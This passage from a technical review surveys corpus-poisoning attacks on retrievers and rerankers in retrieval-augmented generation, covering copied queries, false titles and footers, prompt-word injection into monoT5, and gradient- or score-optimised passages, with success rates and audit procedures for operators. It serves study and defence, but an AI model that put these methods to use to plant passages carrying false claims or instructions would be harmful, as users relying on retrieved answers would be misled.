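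The results show that a reranker can be robust to evidence appearing late in a passage without being robust to copied queries. MonoT5-large put a random passage in the top five in 25.6% of trials when the query was copied at the start of the passage, and in 1.9% when it was copied at the end. Testing only with real evidence, as in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

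GPT-4o as a judge behaved very differently. It never gave a random passage with one, two or three copies of the query a grade of 2 or 3. But when Tamber and Lin put an unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage, GPT-4o gave the passage the top grade of 3 in 53.2% of trials and at least a 2 in 97.9%. A 2 is defensible because the grading instructions define it as a passage that has some answer, possibly "hidden amongst extraneous information", which describes a relevant passage with a stray sentence quite well. The top grade is harder to defend because it is for a passage dedicated to the query.

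Position also had opposite effects on the judge and the retrievers. GPT-4o gave the top grade more often when the unrelated sentence was at the start (53.2%) than at the end (30.6%). Putting a promotion at the end may therefore help with a retriever but make the promotion slightly more noticeable to the judge. When the inserted sentence was potentially hateful, GPT-4o gave the top grade in 41.4% of trials, compared with 63.1% for neutral sentences of similar length. By contrast, passages with potentially hateful sentences reached BGE-base's top five slightly more often than those with neutral ones (49.9% against 43.9%).

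Some language models used to judge relevance can be misled by a copy of the query. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 100-word strings of random words with a query inserted at a random point. With a basic prompt that asked only for a grade, the older GPT-4 rated about 26% of these strings perfectly relevant. Two longer prompts, one of which asked for an explanation, made this error less common. GPT-4o was highly resistant, as it was in Tamber and Lin's tests.

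Alaofi and colleagues also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and human assessors had judged irrelevant. GPT-4 labelled these relevant more often than it did the random words, but mostly gave them the lowest relevant grade, a 1. Across all nine models, real passages were generally harder to judge than random words, so a test that uses only random words may understate how often a model wrongly labels passages with inserted queries as relevant.

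These errors can also get into retrievers. Some developers train ranking models on relevance labels from language models. If a language model labels passages relevant merely because they contain the query's words, the ranking model may learn to make the same mistake. Alaofi and colleagues pointed out this risk but didn't measure it.

### How exact the copy has to be

Keywords are easier to guess than a user's exact wording, and copying only the keywords still had part of the effect in Tamber and Lin's tests. With three copies at the start of a random passage, BGE-base's success at 5 was 19.4% for keywords and 42.9% for full queries. Across the five retrievers, keywords had 35% to 68% of the full query's success rate. Because keywords are shorter than the full query, some of the loss may come from copying less text, not from the missing grammar.

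Alaofi and colleagues inserted queries into text made of random words, either whole or with the query's words scattered. GPT-4 judged the text relevant more often when the query was whole. The arrangement of the query's words therefore affected GPT-4's judgments, although a dense retriever might respond differently.

Keyword tests still assume that the attacker has the right words. *InceptionRAG* (2026) claims that even minor differences in syntax between the copied text and the real query lower a planted passage's rank, and it recommends copying only the informative words. Tamber and Lin argue that attackers don't need the exact query in practice, but they took their keywords from the same query they then ran. This leaves open what happens when a user asks about "cancelling a subscription" and the passage contains a question about "ending a membership". ColDeR's results for different names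 of the same entity suggest that such differences can matter. A direct test would keep the copied text fixed, run five or ten paraphrases of each query, and record how often the passage reaches the top-k.

Success also depends on the type of query. Tamber and Lin put one copy of the query at the start of random passages and used BGE-large to rank them in other collections. Success at 5 was 42.3% on SciFact and 29.2% on Climate-FEVER, compared with 6.8% on FiQA (financial questions) and NFCorpus (medical topics), 1.6% on TREC-COVID and at most 1.9% on the two main query sets. When the query was placed in scrambled words instead, success rose to 99.5% on SciFact and 98.4% on Climate-FEVER.

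The queries in both SciFact and Climate-FEVER are claims to be verified, and Tamber and Lin think this may be why the attack works better on them. This is plausible because a copied claim reads like a statement from a real document, whereas few documents contain the questions people type into a search box. Collection size can't be the whole explanation, since SciFact has about 5,000 documents and Climate-FEVER has 5.4 million. Query length can't be either, since Chang and colleagues found that queries average 12.4 words in SciFact and 10.6 in TREC-COVID, where the attack almost always failed. A single copy of the query will probably be more effective against fact-checking tools than the results for ordinary questions suggest.

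### Newer embedding models

Most of the retrievers in these experiments are from 2024 or earlier. Chang and colleagues partly replicated the experiments on gte-modernbert-base, a newer open model with 139 million parameters. They used 100 queries from each of 11 BEIR collections and planted one text per query. The text was a paragraph of about 60 words that told the language model what to answer and was unrelated to the query's subject.

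Without a copy of the query, this text never reached the top five in any collection. Putting a copy in front of it brought what Chang and colleagues call "only modest gains", which agrees with Tamber and Lin's results for a single copy of the query in unrelated text of about the same length. On ArguAna the success rate was around 20%. Its queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, and Chang and colleagues compare prefixes of a few tokens each, so the copy may have included only the beginning of the argument.

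The replication used one copy of the query, so it doesn't show whether the newer model would also be vulnerable to two or three. Testing more copies is more important, because the fine-tuned E5 went from 0.0% with one copy to 46.8% with three. An operator can test any model by putting one, two and three copies of real queries at the start and end of unrelated passages from the index, then ranking each edited passage against the full collection. Passages that already rank between fifth and twentieth are also worth testing, because they have to move up the least to reach the top results.

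## What titles, tags and footers do to a passage's score

Unlike a copied question, a title or tag doesn't look out of place in a passage. Metadata-like text is text that looks like a description of the passage, such as a title, a list of tags, a header or a footer. Many operators add such text themselves because a chunk cut from a long document often lacks the words that identify it. For instance, a paragraph about supply-chain risks in an annual report may name neither the company nor the year. Most of the evidence on how metadata-like text affects rankings comes from this legitimate practice.

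### Labels that operators add

Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested labels on 25 annual reports from five US technology companies. These reports repeat much of their wording from one company and year to the next. The researchers cut them into 4,490 chunks of about 350 tokens and wrote 120 questions, each about a particular company and year. They embedded every chunk without a label, with a label before it, and with the same label after it. The label listed fields such as the company, form type, section and year.

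The table combines the paper's two kinds of question, 60 of each. A supporting chunk is one that a language model had cited as the source of the correct answer.

| Embedding model | Label | Supporting chunk in the top five | No supporting chunk found |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | none | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | at the end | 50.8% | 2.5% |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | at the start | 60.0% | 4.2% |
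| bge-m3 | none | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| bge-m3 | at the end | 39.2% | 9.2% |
| bge-m3 | at the start | 60.0% | 4.2% |

The label helped in both places, but it brought more supporting chunks into the top five when it was at the start. The difference between start and end was 25 questions for bge-m3 and 11 for OpenAI's model. bge-m3 favoured early text in PosIR, so its large difference is consistent with position bias. But encoders have also seen many more titles above a text than below it in training, which could also explain the difference, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. OpenAI's model had fewer complete failures with the label at the end, but only by two questions.

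Part of the benefit probably comes from matching words. The questions were about a specific company and year, and the label repeats both. Yousuf and colleagues found that results fell more when they left the company and year out of the label than when they left out the section title. They also embedded the label separately and averaged its vector with the chunk's, so the label had no position. This put a supporting chunk in the top five for 61.7% of questions with OpenAI's model and 53.3% with bge-m3. A label can therefore work about as well without coming early in the text if it has enough weight.

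A title chain is a label made of the document's title and the headings above the chunk. In *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes*, Yang (2026) removed the title chains from 4,027 chunks of a private knowledge base and re-embedded the chunks. The top result changed for 86.9% of 1,600 queries, and the top five stayed the same for only 8%.

These figures measure how often the results changed, not whether they improved. About half the queries had no answer in the knowledge base, so their top results were weak matches that could easily swap places. A language model also reordered the top 20 before the final count, which may explain some of the changes. Yang does report slightly better rankings with title chains on 880 of the queries. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result) was 0.572 with title chains and 0.530 without.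 Yang calls this only a trend, because the two language models that graded the results hardly agreed on chunks without title chains. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.04 on those chunks and 0.45 on chunks with title chains. Yang attributes the low agreement to the graders being unable to tell what an unlabelled chunk was about. If so, labels affect how results are graded as well as how they are ranked.

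In *ConTra*, Hou and Chen (2026) measured how labels affect each stage of a search. A small language model wrote a prefix for each chunk to show where it fits in its document. Qwen3-Embedding-4B then retrieved 15 chunks, and a reranker reordered them. The tests came from ConTEB, a benchmark emphasising chunks that are hard to identify without their document.

| Retriever sees the prefix | Reranker sees the prefix | Recall in the top 15 | Final nDCG@10 |
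|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.769 | 0.648 |
| yes | no | 0.848 | 0.692 |
| no | yes | 0.769 | 0.694 |
| yes | yes | 0.848 | 0.759 |

The prefix helped about as much in embedding as in reranking, and the two gains added up. A reranker that receives the prefix can therefore reinforce its effect instead of checking it. The Qwen3 embedding models use last-token pooling, so text at the start of a passage can help even with that method.

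Labels might also help the language model that writes the answer, which would make their effect on ranking look larger than it is. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) avoids this problem by adding the source paper's title to each chunk for ranking only and giving the answering model the same plain text as before. Retrieval of evidence improved greatly, and all five answering models did better.

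### Real headings against shuffled ones

Adding any text to a chunk changes its embedding, so comparing labelled and unlabelled chunks can't show whether the label's meaning matters or whether any label of that kind would help. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* separates these two possibilities using placebo text, which matches the text under test in format and length but lacks its true content.

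The experiment used two collections. One had 200 long Wikipedia articles and 951 queries written by a language model, and the other had 1,585 papers on language processing and 4,303 questions from human readers. The researchers removed the original headings and had a language model divide each document into sections and write new ones. The "true path" of a chunk was the document's title followed by the headings above the chunk. For the placebo, they gave each chunk a path with the same number of levels from another document, so the label looked normal but described different content.

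They measured quality with a version of nDCG@10 in which a chunk earns credit only for evidence that higher-ranked chunks haven't already covered. These are the results for bge-large, the stronger of their two embedding models (the first two Wikipedia figures follow from differences the paper reports):

| Chunks | Text in front of the chunk | Wikipedia | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | none | 0.362 | 0.098 |
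| Fixed size | context written by a language model | 0.391 | 0.114 |
| Cut at section boundaries | none | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Cut at section boundaries | shuffled path | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| Cut at section boundaries | true path | 0.413 | 0.125 |

True paths beat shuffled ones by 0.0099 on Wikipedia (95% confidence interval 0.0024 to 0.0173) and by 0.0161 on the papers (0.0114 to 0.0207). The gain therefore came from the label's content, not from its brackets, separators or extra tokens. On Wikipedia, a shuffled path was no better or worse than no path. On the papers, it did worse than no path, which accounts for about half the difference between true and shuffled paths there. Comparing only true and shuffled paths would therefore have overstated the benefit of true ones.

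Adding the true path has a small effect. Cutting at section boundaries instead of at a fixed size added 0.041 on Wikipedia and 0.019 on the papers, two to four times as much. In a second statistical model, the difference between true and shuffled paths was significant on the papers but not on Wikipedia (p = 0.487). The researchers planned this analysis in advance but consider it too conservative, because it treats differences in difficulty between queries as noise. Their main analysis compares the same queries under both conditions, which is the better method for small effects.

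Most of the benefit came from the first level of the path. On Wikipedia, the score rose from 0.403 without a path to 0.412 with one level and 0.413 with two or three. This agrees with the results on the annual reports, where the fields that identify the whole document mattered more than the section title.

Labels had a much larger effect on the annual reports, probably because of the queries. For Wikipedia, a filter rejected any query that shared four consecutive words with the evidence, and a language model then paraphrased the rest. A quarter of the Wikipedia queries were deliberately written without naming their subject. The annual report questions asked about particular companies and years, which thousands of otherwise similar chunks didn't mention. Labels are likely to matter most in collections of near-identical documents, such as contracts, filings and product pages.

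### What a false label could do

The paper concludes that a prefix's value depends on whether it is true of the chunk. This is good advice for operators, but an encoder receives the label and the chunk as one piece of text and can't check whether the label is true. A true path presumably helps because it names the chunk's subject, which is also what people ask about when they need that chunk. The shuffled paths were both false and unrelated to the queries. The experiment didn't test a path that is false of the chunk but matches the query, which is what somebody planting a passage would write.

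Several related results suggest that such a label raises a passage's score, but a non-exhaustive search found no direct tests on text passages.

In the embeddings of the annual reports, chunks from the same company and year were more similar to each other than to other chunks by 0.054 on average. Adding labels at the start of the chunks increased this difference to 0.155. A planted chunk labelled with the same company and year would probably also move closer to those chunks, whatever the rest of its text contained.

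Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026), in *Faithful or Findable?*, had a language model rewrite the titles, descriptions and tags of about 1,000 public datasets to make them easier to find. The rewritten text raised a dense retriever's nDCG@10 from 0.5628 to 0.5766, the highest result of the six kinds of generated metadata they tested. It was also the least faithful, since the original metadata supported only 53% of its claims. When the model also received a summary of the dataset, support rose to 82%, and nDCG@10 was 0.5652. Text with many unsupported claims could therefore still rank well. But most of the unsupported claims were unverified, with about 5% contradicted, and 37 queries are too few to draw firm conclusions from such small differences. The study also can't show that the unsupported claims caused the gain.

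The closest direct test uses images. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) added false captions to a collection of captioned images, one per query, without changing the images. Each caption was written to match its query and support a wrong answer. On one benchmark, the entry with the false caption ranked first for more than 35% of queries with all four retrievers. On another, it ranked in the top two for up to 90% of queries with some retrievers. These captions could have more influence than a title on a text passage, because the retrieval score counts the caption as a separate component, while a title above a 250-word passage is encoded with the rest of the text in one vector. The experiment also had no placebo captions.

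Accurate titles may make retrieval worse on some queries. Yang's complete system, which changed chunk boundaries as well as adding title chains, did 16.7% worse on distractor queries, which were designed to mislead it. Yang suggests that the retriever may have relied too much on keywords in the titles, but didn't test this.

The toy model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a planted passage has 250 words, all unrelated to the query, and every word counts equally. A ten-word label that matches the query gives it a cosine of only 0.04. If half the passage is already about the query's subject, the label raises the cosine from 0.707 to 0.734. That could change the order of passages with similar scores but wouldn't get an irrelevant one into the top results. A single copied query behaved the same way. The gain would be larger for shorter passages and for encoders that give extra weight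 to the opening.

Automatic labels also let a single edit affect more chunks. If a system puts the document's title in front of every chunk, whoever writes the title controls how every chunk begins, whereas the title would normally affect only the first. The author of a long document could use one misleading title to shift the embeddings of a hundred chunks, including those whose own text is unchanged.

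### Footers

A footer is at a disadvantage in a retriever that favours early text, and it is the first text cut if the chunk is too long. A footer written into a document also appears only in the last chunk unless the system repeats it. Queries copied into a passage, which serve a similar purpose, usually had less effect at the end than at the start.

Last-token pooling could reverse this, because a footer comes last, and the end of a passage had the most influence on several of Yu and colleagues' text generators before retrieval training. But that training can remove the tendency, so the pooling rule alone doesn't show whether a footer will have much influence. Footers are also worth testing on NV-Embed-v2, which did better on late evidence in PosIR.

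The annual-report study is the only direct measurement of true footers the search found. Moving the label to the end reduced its benefit, but compared with no label, it still raised the share of questions with a supporting chunk in the top five by 18 percentage points for OpenAI's model and 9 points for bge-m3. Neither result settles the question about last-token pooling, since bge-m3 uses the first token and the pooling rule of OpenAI's model isn't public. The search found no test of shuffled footers, of false footers that match the query, or of any footer on a model known to use last-token pooling.

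### Words from a reranker's own prompt

Some rerankers have a weakness that doesn't depend on the query. monoT5 receives the query and the passage in a fixed template that ends with "Relevant:", and it ranks passages by the probability that the next word is "true". In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding words like these to a passage raises its rank. They added words one to five times at the start, at the end or in random places, and ranked each edited passage among 1,000 candidates from BM25.

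The table shows the average change in rank on the TREC DL19 queries for two sizes of monoT5 and for TAS-B, a dense retriever. A plus sign means passages moved up. Each figure is for the position and number of repetitions that worked best for that model, so it overstates what an attacker would achieve without trying every combination.

| Added word | monoT5-base | monoT5-3B | TAS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
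| "relevant:" | +63.6 | −4.3 | +4.7 |
| "information:" | +57.4 | +6.2 | −1.1 |
| "significant" | +11.3 | +5.3 | +10.8 |
| "pertinent" | −4.7 | −6.5 | +15.4 |
| "important" | −5.2 | +42.3 | +4.7 |

Adding "relevant:" moved passages up by 63.6 places on average in monoT5-base. Adding "true" moved them down by an average of 9.1 places even in its best setting. "Relevant: false" raised passages more than "relevant: true" (47.4 places against 31.1), so the gain didn't come simply from labelling a passage as relevant. "Information:", a control that isn't in the prompt template, worked almost as well as "relevant:". The weakness therefore seems to involve more than the words of the prompt, and a filter that looks only for those words would miss much of it. Passages that already ranked high moved less, which limits the damage at the top of the list.

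The effects also vary between models. With the largest monoT5, "relevant:" had almost no effect, but "important" moved passages up by 42.3 places. An attacker who doesn't know which reranker is in use therefore can't rely on any one word, and an operator who replaces a model can't assume that the new one will have the same weakness.

monoT5 almost always responded best to words at the start, while the models based on BERT, including TAS-B, generally responded best to words at the end. For TAS-B this is the opposite of what early bias would suggest. One possible reason is that a word with little meaning does less harm at the end, where it doesn't displace the opening of the passage, but that wouldn't explain why the passages rose. Parry and colleagues tested repeated single words, which are very different from a real footer. The result is still a good reason to test both ends of a passage.

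### A test with seven versions of each passage

An operator can measure the effects of labels by pairing each of a set of real queries with a passage from the index that is on a related subject but doesn't answer the query. Passages ranked between about fifth and fiftieth are the most useful. Each passage needs seven versions: one without a label, and two for each of three labels, with the label at the start in one and at the end in the other.

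The true label describes the passage correctly. The shuffled label is the true label of a passage in a different document and is unrelated to the query. The query-matching label names the subject of the query but doesn't describe the passage correctly. All three should have the same format and number of tokens and look like the labels in the live system. The query-matching label shouldn't copy the query's wording, or the test will measure the effect of repeating the query instead. One way to avoid this is to write the label from one phrasing of the question and search with another.

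As in the test that moves the evidence, the operator records each version's similarity to the query and its rank in the full collection. If the live system uses a reranker, the operator should record the ranks before and after reranking. The invented scores below show how to read the results.

| Label | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| True | 0.52 | 0.51 |
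| Query-matching | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Each comparison isolates one effect:

- Shuffled minus none is the effect of adding any label of that form. Here it is −0.02 at the start and −0.01 at the end, so the mere presence of a label costs the passage a little.
- True minus shuffled is the effect of describing the passage correctly, which is 0.04 at the start and 0.02 at the end.
- Query-matching minus shuffled is the effect of matching the query, since both labels are false. It is 0.10 at the start and 0.04 at the end.
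- Query-matching minus true is what someone gains by lying instead of labelling the passage honestly, 0.06 at the start and 0.02 at the end.

The effect of position on the matching content is 0.06, the difference between the two results in the third comparison (0.10 − 0.04). Directly comparing the query-matching label at the start and at the end would give 0.05, because that difference includes the slightly larger penalty for putting any label at the start.

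The test needs enough queries to detect small effects. On Wikipedia, 951 queries gave a confidence interval of about ±0.0075 around the difference between true and shuffled paths. With 200 similar queries it would be about ±0.016, too wide to detect a difference of 0.01 in nDCG. Queries about the same document tend to succeed or fail together, so if the test includes several per document, the operator should calculate the interval by resampling whole documents, as the placebo study did.

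## How far simple edits go compared with optimised passages

Anyone can edit a passage by hand to include a copied query or a false title. An attacker who can run the retriever, or get embeddings from it, can instead use a program to search for wording that scores well. These optimised passages succeed in many cases where hand-made edits fail, so an audit that tries only hand-made edits can make a retriever look safer than it is.

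### The aim as a formula

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, set the aim that most later work has adopted. Given a set Q of queries, the program looks for the passage p with the highest average similarity to them:

maximise (1/|Q|) · Σ R(q)·R(p), summed over all queries q in Q,

where R(q) and R(p) are the embeddings and |Q| is the number of queries.

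The attacker wants p to outscore the k-th passage for as many queries as possible. An attacker who can't read the collection doesn't know the k-th passage's scores, so the formula uses the average similarity instead. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) derive it this way in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. In their tests, passages with a higher average similarity reached the top ten for more queries.

The sum simplifies to m·R(p), where m is the average of the query embeddings. The program therefore only has to find text whose embedding points towards a single vector, m, however many queries there are.

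The more the queries differ from each other, the less closely any one passage can match them all. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and every pair of queries has a cosine similarity of c. The best possible passage for a large set of queries then has an average cosine similarity of √c to them, which is 0.9 if c is 0.81 and 0.5 if c is 0.25. For a single query, the limit is 1. Attackers can partly avoid this limit by grouping similar queries and planting one passage per group, as both papers do.

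### What gradients, scores and rankings add

An attacker with the retriever's parameters can calculate gradients, which estimate how much the score would change if one token replaced another. The attacker then tests only the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Zhong and colleagues adapted this method from HotFlip, an earlier attack on text classifiers. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes by comparing each passage with the average embedding of a batch of queries instead of with each query separately.

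An attacker who doesn't have the embedding model's parameters can still score candidate texts if a company sells access to the same model. Chang and colleagues generate random fragments, score them, and make the next batch more like the highest-scoring ones. This cost about $0.21 per target query with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and the attacker doesn't have to contact the target system until the planted text is ready.

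Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, assume even less access. Their attacker sees only the ten documents that a system returns for each query, after a reranker has ordered them. The attacker submits those documents as new queries to collect enough lists to train a substitute retriever that imitates the real one. The attacker then joins a document related to the target query to the one being promoted, and uses the substitute's gradients to replace words with synonyms. Wei and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks on dense retrievers, especially for documents that started far down the ranking. Some of the gain may come from adding the related document, a simple edit that needs no gradients. For an auditor, the fair baseline is therefore the same two documents joined without the synonym replacements.

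### Attacks on queries the attacker has not seen

Zhong and colleagues optimised passages on training queries from Natural Questions, planted them among 2.7 million others, and searched with separate test queries. The table shows the percentage of test queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20, along with the results Li and colleagues got when they reran the original code.

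| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 10 passages, original | 10 passages, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 48.4 | 52.5 | 84.0 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
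| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

Most of the original results held up in the rerun, but the fine-tuned Contriever was far more vulnerable than first reported. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original paper, but a single typo wouldn't explain why all six of their comparisons for this model, three of them on MS MARCO, showed higher vulnerability in the rerun.

Fifty passages optimised for Contriever on Natural Questions also reached the top 20 for 69.6% to 100% of queries in eight other collections, including one on finance. They never succeeded against BM25. They also carried no message, because every token was chosen to raise their ranking. When Zhong and colleagues kept a fixed false claim at the start of each passage, the success rate on Contriever fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten.

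Contriever is an unusually easy target because it ranks by unscaled dot product, so a passage can score highly for many queries just by having a very long vector. In one example from Ben-Tov and Sharif, an optimised passage scored 4.29 with the fine-tuned Contriever, while the best genuine passage scored 1.97 and the query's own text scored 2.36. Many poisoning studies, including *PoisonedRAG*, use Contriever, and their success rates may not apply to retrievers that use cosine similarity.

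Li and colleagues also tried an attack that uses no queries. It groups the passages of the collection and targets the average embedding of each group. Planting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, about one passage in ArguAna and six in FiQA, put a planted passage in the top 20 for over 80% of queries with both versions of Contriever. The attack had little effect on either version of DPR or on Dragon+. Planted passages had much longer vectors than genuine ones in Contriever (8.51 against 1.69 on average) but only slightly longer ones in Dragon+ (70.87 against 65.65), which may be why Dragon+ was more resistant. The attack requires the text of the collection, which an attacker with insert-only access can't read.

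### Optimised text against copied queries

The most direct comparison comes from Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE, a gradient-based attack that replaces several tokens in each round. Every planted passage starts with a message the attacker wants people to read, either alone or followed by copies of known queries or optimised text. These results are for E5, which uses cosine similarity, on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. An attack succeeds if at least one planted passage reaches the top ten.

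| Target | Planted passages | Message alone | With copied queries | With optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 0% | 58.8% | 100% |
| Unseen queries about mortgages | 10 | 0% | 1% | 72% |
| Unseen queries about Harry Potter | 10 | 0% | 5% | 81% |
| Unseen queries on any subject | 100 | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |

For each of the two subjects, the attacker had half of the queries that mention it, and the test used the other half. The test had only about 60 queries on Harry Potter, so 5% is about three queries. The gap between 5% and 81% is still far too large to be chance.

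A list of real mortgage queries does badly on other mortgage queries, even though the target is the average of such queries. The encoder reads the list as a single text, so the list's embedding can be some way from the average of the individual queries' embeddings.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried a more careful edit, in which a language model summarised the top search results for the known queries. This had a higher success rate than copying the queries, at 18% on Harry Potter and 2% on mortgages, but it requires access to the search results and still falls far short of optimised text.

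Optimised passages also outperformed plain ones in less controlled conditions. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten passages they had optimised on MS MARCO queries at random points in the first Harry Potter book. They then loaded all seven books into OpenWebUI, a chat application that divides documents into chunks itself. The planted message reached the top three results for 65% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% without the optimised text. In another test, ten optimised advertisements for an invented phone brand reached the top ten for 76.2% of unseen queries about buying a phone, compared with 0% for ten plain copies of the advertisement.

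Success varied widely between retrievers. With ten passages per subject, average success over eight subjects was 100% for Contriever, 70% for E5, 38% for MiniLM and 27% for a cosine-similarity version of MPNet. Among newer models, GTE-ModernBERT averaged 53%, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B 43% and Stella-1.5B 20%. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are easier to attack when even unrelated texts have similar embeddings, as in E5, because one passage can then be close to many queries. They present this as a correlation. However, genuine passages would also score higher in such a model, which should make the top ten harder to enter.

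### Why copied queries look strong in some studies and weak in others

Copying the question into a planted passage worked very well in *PoisonedRAG* but poorly in most of Tamber and Lin's single-copy tests. Differences in the studies' conditions partly explain the gap.

Whether the attacker knows the query matters most. Copied queries had high success rates only in tests that searched with the same query the attacker had copied. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's main tests, adding one copy of a single known query after the attacker's message put the passage in the top ten in 31% to 96% of cases across nine retrievers. When the attacker knew only the subject, copied queries almost always failed, except with Contriever.

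The amount of unrelated text matters too. Ben-Tov and Sharif's messages were single sentences, much shorter than Tamber and Lin's passages. In the toy model, cutting the unrelated text from 58 words to 12 raises the cosine for one copy of a six-word query from 0.10 to 0.45. The difference in length may also explain why extra copies helped in Tamber and Lin's tests but not in Ben-Tov and Sharif's, where a single copy already made up a large part of the text and filling the remaining space with more copies did worse than adding one.

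The false texts in *PoisonedRAG* were also on the right subject, unlike the instruction that Chang and colleagues planted. That instruction never reached the top five by itself, and adding a copy of the query helped little. Putting an optimised fragment of five to ten tokens in front of it raised the success rate to nearly 100% in seven of the 11 collections. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, about 15 tokens were enough for more than 80%.

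Competition from genuine passages also affects the result. Chang and colleagues measured it by the similarity between the query and the fifth-ranked genuine passage. On MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 where it failed. The size of the collection showed no clear relation to success. Weak competition may be one reason copied queries did well in a smaller test on one person's emails from the Enron corpus. A planted email that began with a copy of the query reached the top five for all ten questions with three of four kinds of message, and for about 60% with the fourth. It did so even though the AI agent often reworded the question before searching.

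Ben-Tov and Sharif's optimised passages contain many words from the queries or their subject, mixed with unrelated ones. In the email test, combining an optimised fragment with a copy of the query at the front worked best. For one kind of message, the average similarity to the query was 0.76 with only the copied query, 0.85 with only the fragment and 0.88 with both.

For some retrievers, a copied query is as effective as the optimised attack. On Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a message followed by one copy of a known query ranked first for 98% of queries, compared with 96% for optimised text. The copy was at the end of the passage, where last-token pooling might give it extra weight. Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't test the copy at the start, so the result doesn't show that pooling caused the high ranking.

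### Whether a passage made for one retriever works on another

In the earlier studies, passages optimised on one retriever almost never worked on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever. Li and colleagues tested seven retrievers, and the success rate was 0.0% for most combinations. GASLITE's passages did transfer between closely related models, such as Arctic and E5, but less often when they targeted a wide range of queries.

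Chang and colleagues had more success with short fragments, each aimed at one known query in FiQA. Fragments made on one Qwen model reached the top five on the other Qwen models for 80% to 100% of queries. Fragments made on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across all eight models, including OpenAI's own, but fragments made on the other seven reached the top five on OpenAI's for at most 30% of queries. Apart from the 74% average, these rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each is based on about ten queries, so small differences between models mean little.

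The results probably conflict with the earlier studies mostly because the targets differ. Pushing one passage into the top five for one known query allows more error than covering thousands of unseen queries with 50 passages. An attack's failure to transfer to broad queries therefore doesn't show that a retriever is safe against an attacker targeting one likely question.

### Position or choice of tokens

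Optimised text is usually at one end of a passage, so its success could depend on its position as well as its tokens. To separate the two effects, Chang and colleagues optimised a fragment at the start of the planted text, then moved it further in without changing its tokens. The success rate stayed above 50% at every position for most of the eight models, but for OpenAI's model it fell from 80% at the start to nearly 0% at position 20.

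They also scattered the fragment's tokens at random through the text. The table gives success at 5 on FiQA.

| Model | Tokens together at the start | Tokens scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GTE-ModernBERT | 100% | 90% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 100% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 100% | 80% |
| Voyage-3.5-lite | 100% | 88% |
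| Qwen text-embedding-v4 | 100% | 86% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 90% | 6% |

Chang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's model encodes position more strongly, which outsiders can't check. But scattering the tokens also removed most of the fine-tuned Contriever's vulnerability. Scattering separates adjacent tokens, so some of the loss may come from breaking up combinations of tokens rather than from changing their positions.

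The models with high success rates may still be sensitive to position, because a fragment whose score is well above the fifth-best can lose some of its similarity to the query and still count as a success. To measure the effect of position, a tester would have to record the similarity scores at each position as well as the success rate.

Ben-Tov and Sharif let the attacker choose new tokens for each position. With one planted passage, average success at 10 was 55.2% with the optimised text before the message, 52.3% with it in the middle and 52.6% with it after. Results varied by about 17 percentage points between runs, so these differences could easily be chance. Chang and colleagues likewise recovered a 60% success rate against OpenAI's model by optimising the fragment at the end of the text. Optimisation can therefore make up for much of the disadvantage of a bad position. Retraining a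 retriever to treat all positions evenly would probably weaken hand-made edits more than optimised ones.

### Estimating the worst case without writing an attack

Operators can estimate how vulnerable a retriever is to optimised passages without producing any. Ben-Tov and Sharif added the average query embedding to the index, as if it were a passage's embedding, and counted how often it reached the top ten. For queries about a single subject, GASLITE's real passages achieved most of that success rate.

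For queries on any subject, the gap between the success rates of real passages and ideal vectors depended on the retriever. With 100 planted items, the success rate against MiniLM was 0.9% for real passages and 1.3% for ideal vectors, so better optimisation would gain little. Against E5, the rates were 9.5% and 47.1%, so even an audit that uses today's optimised passages could understate the risk.

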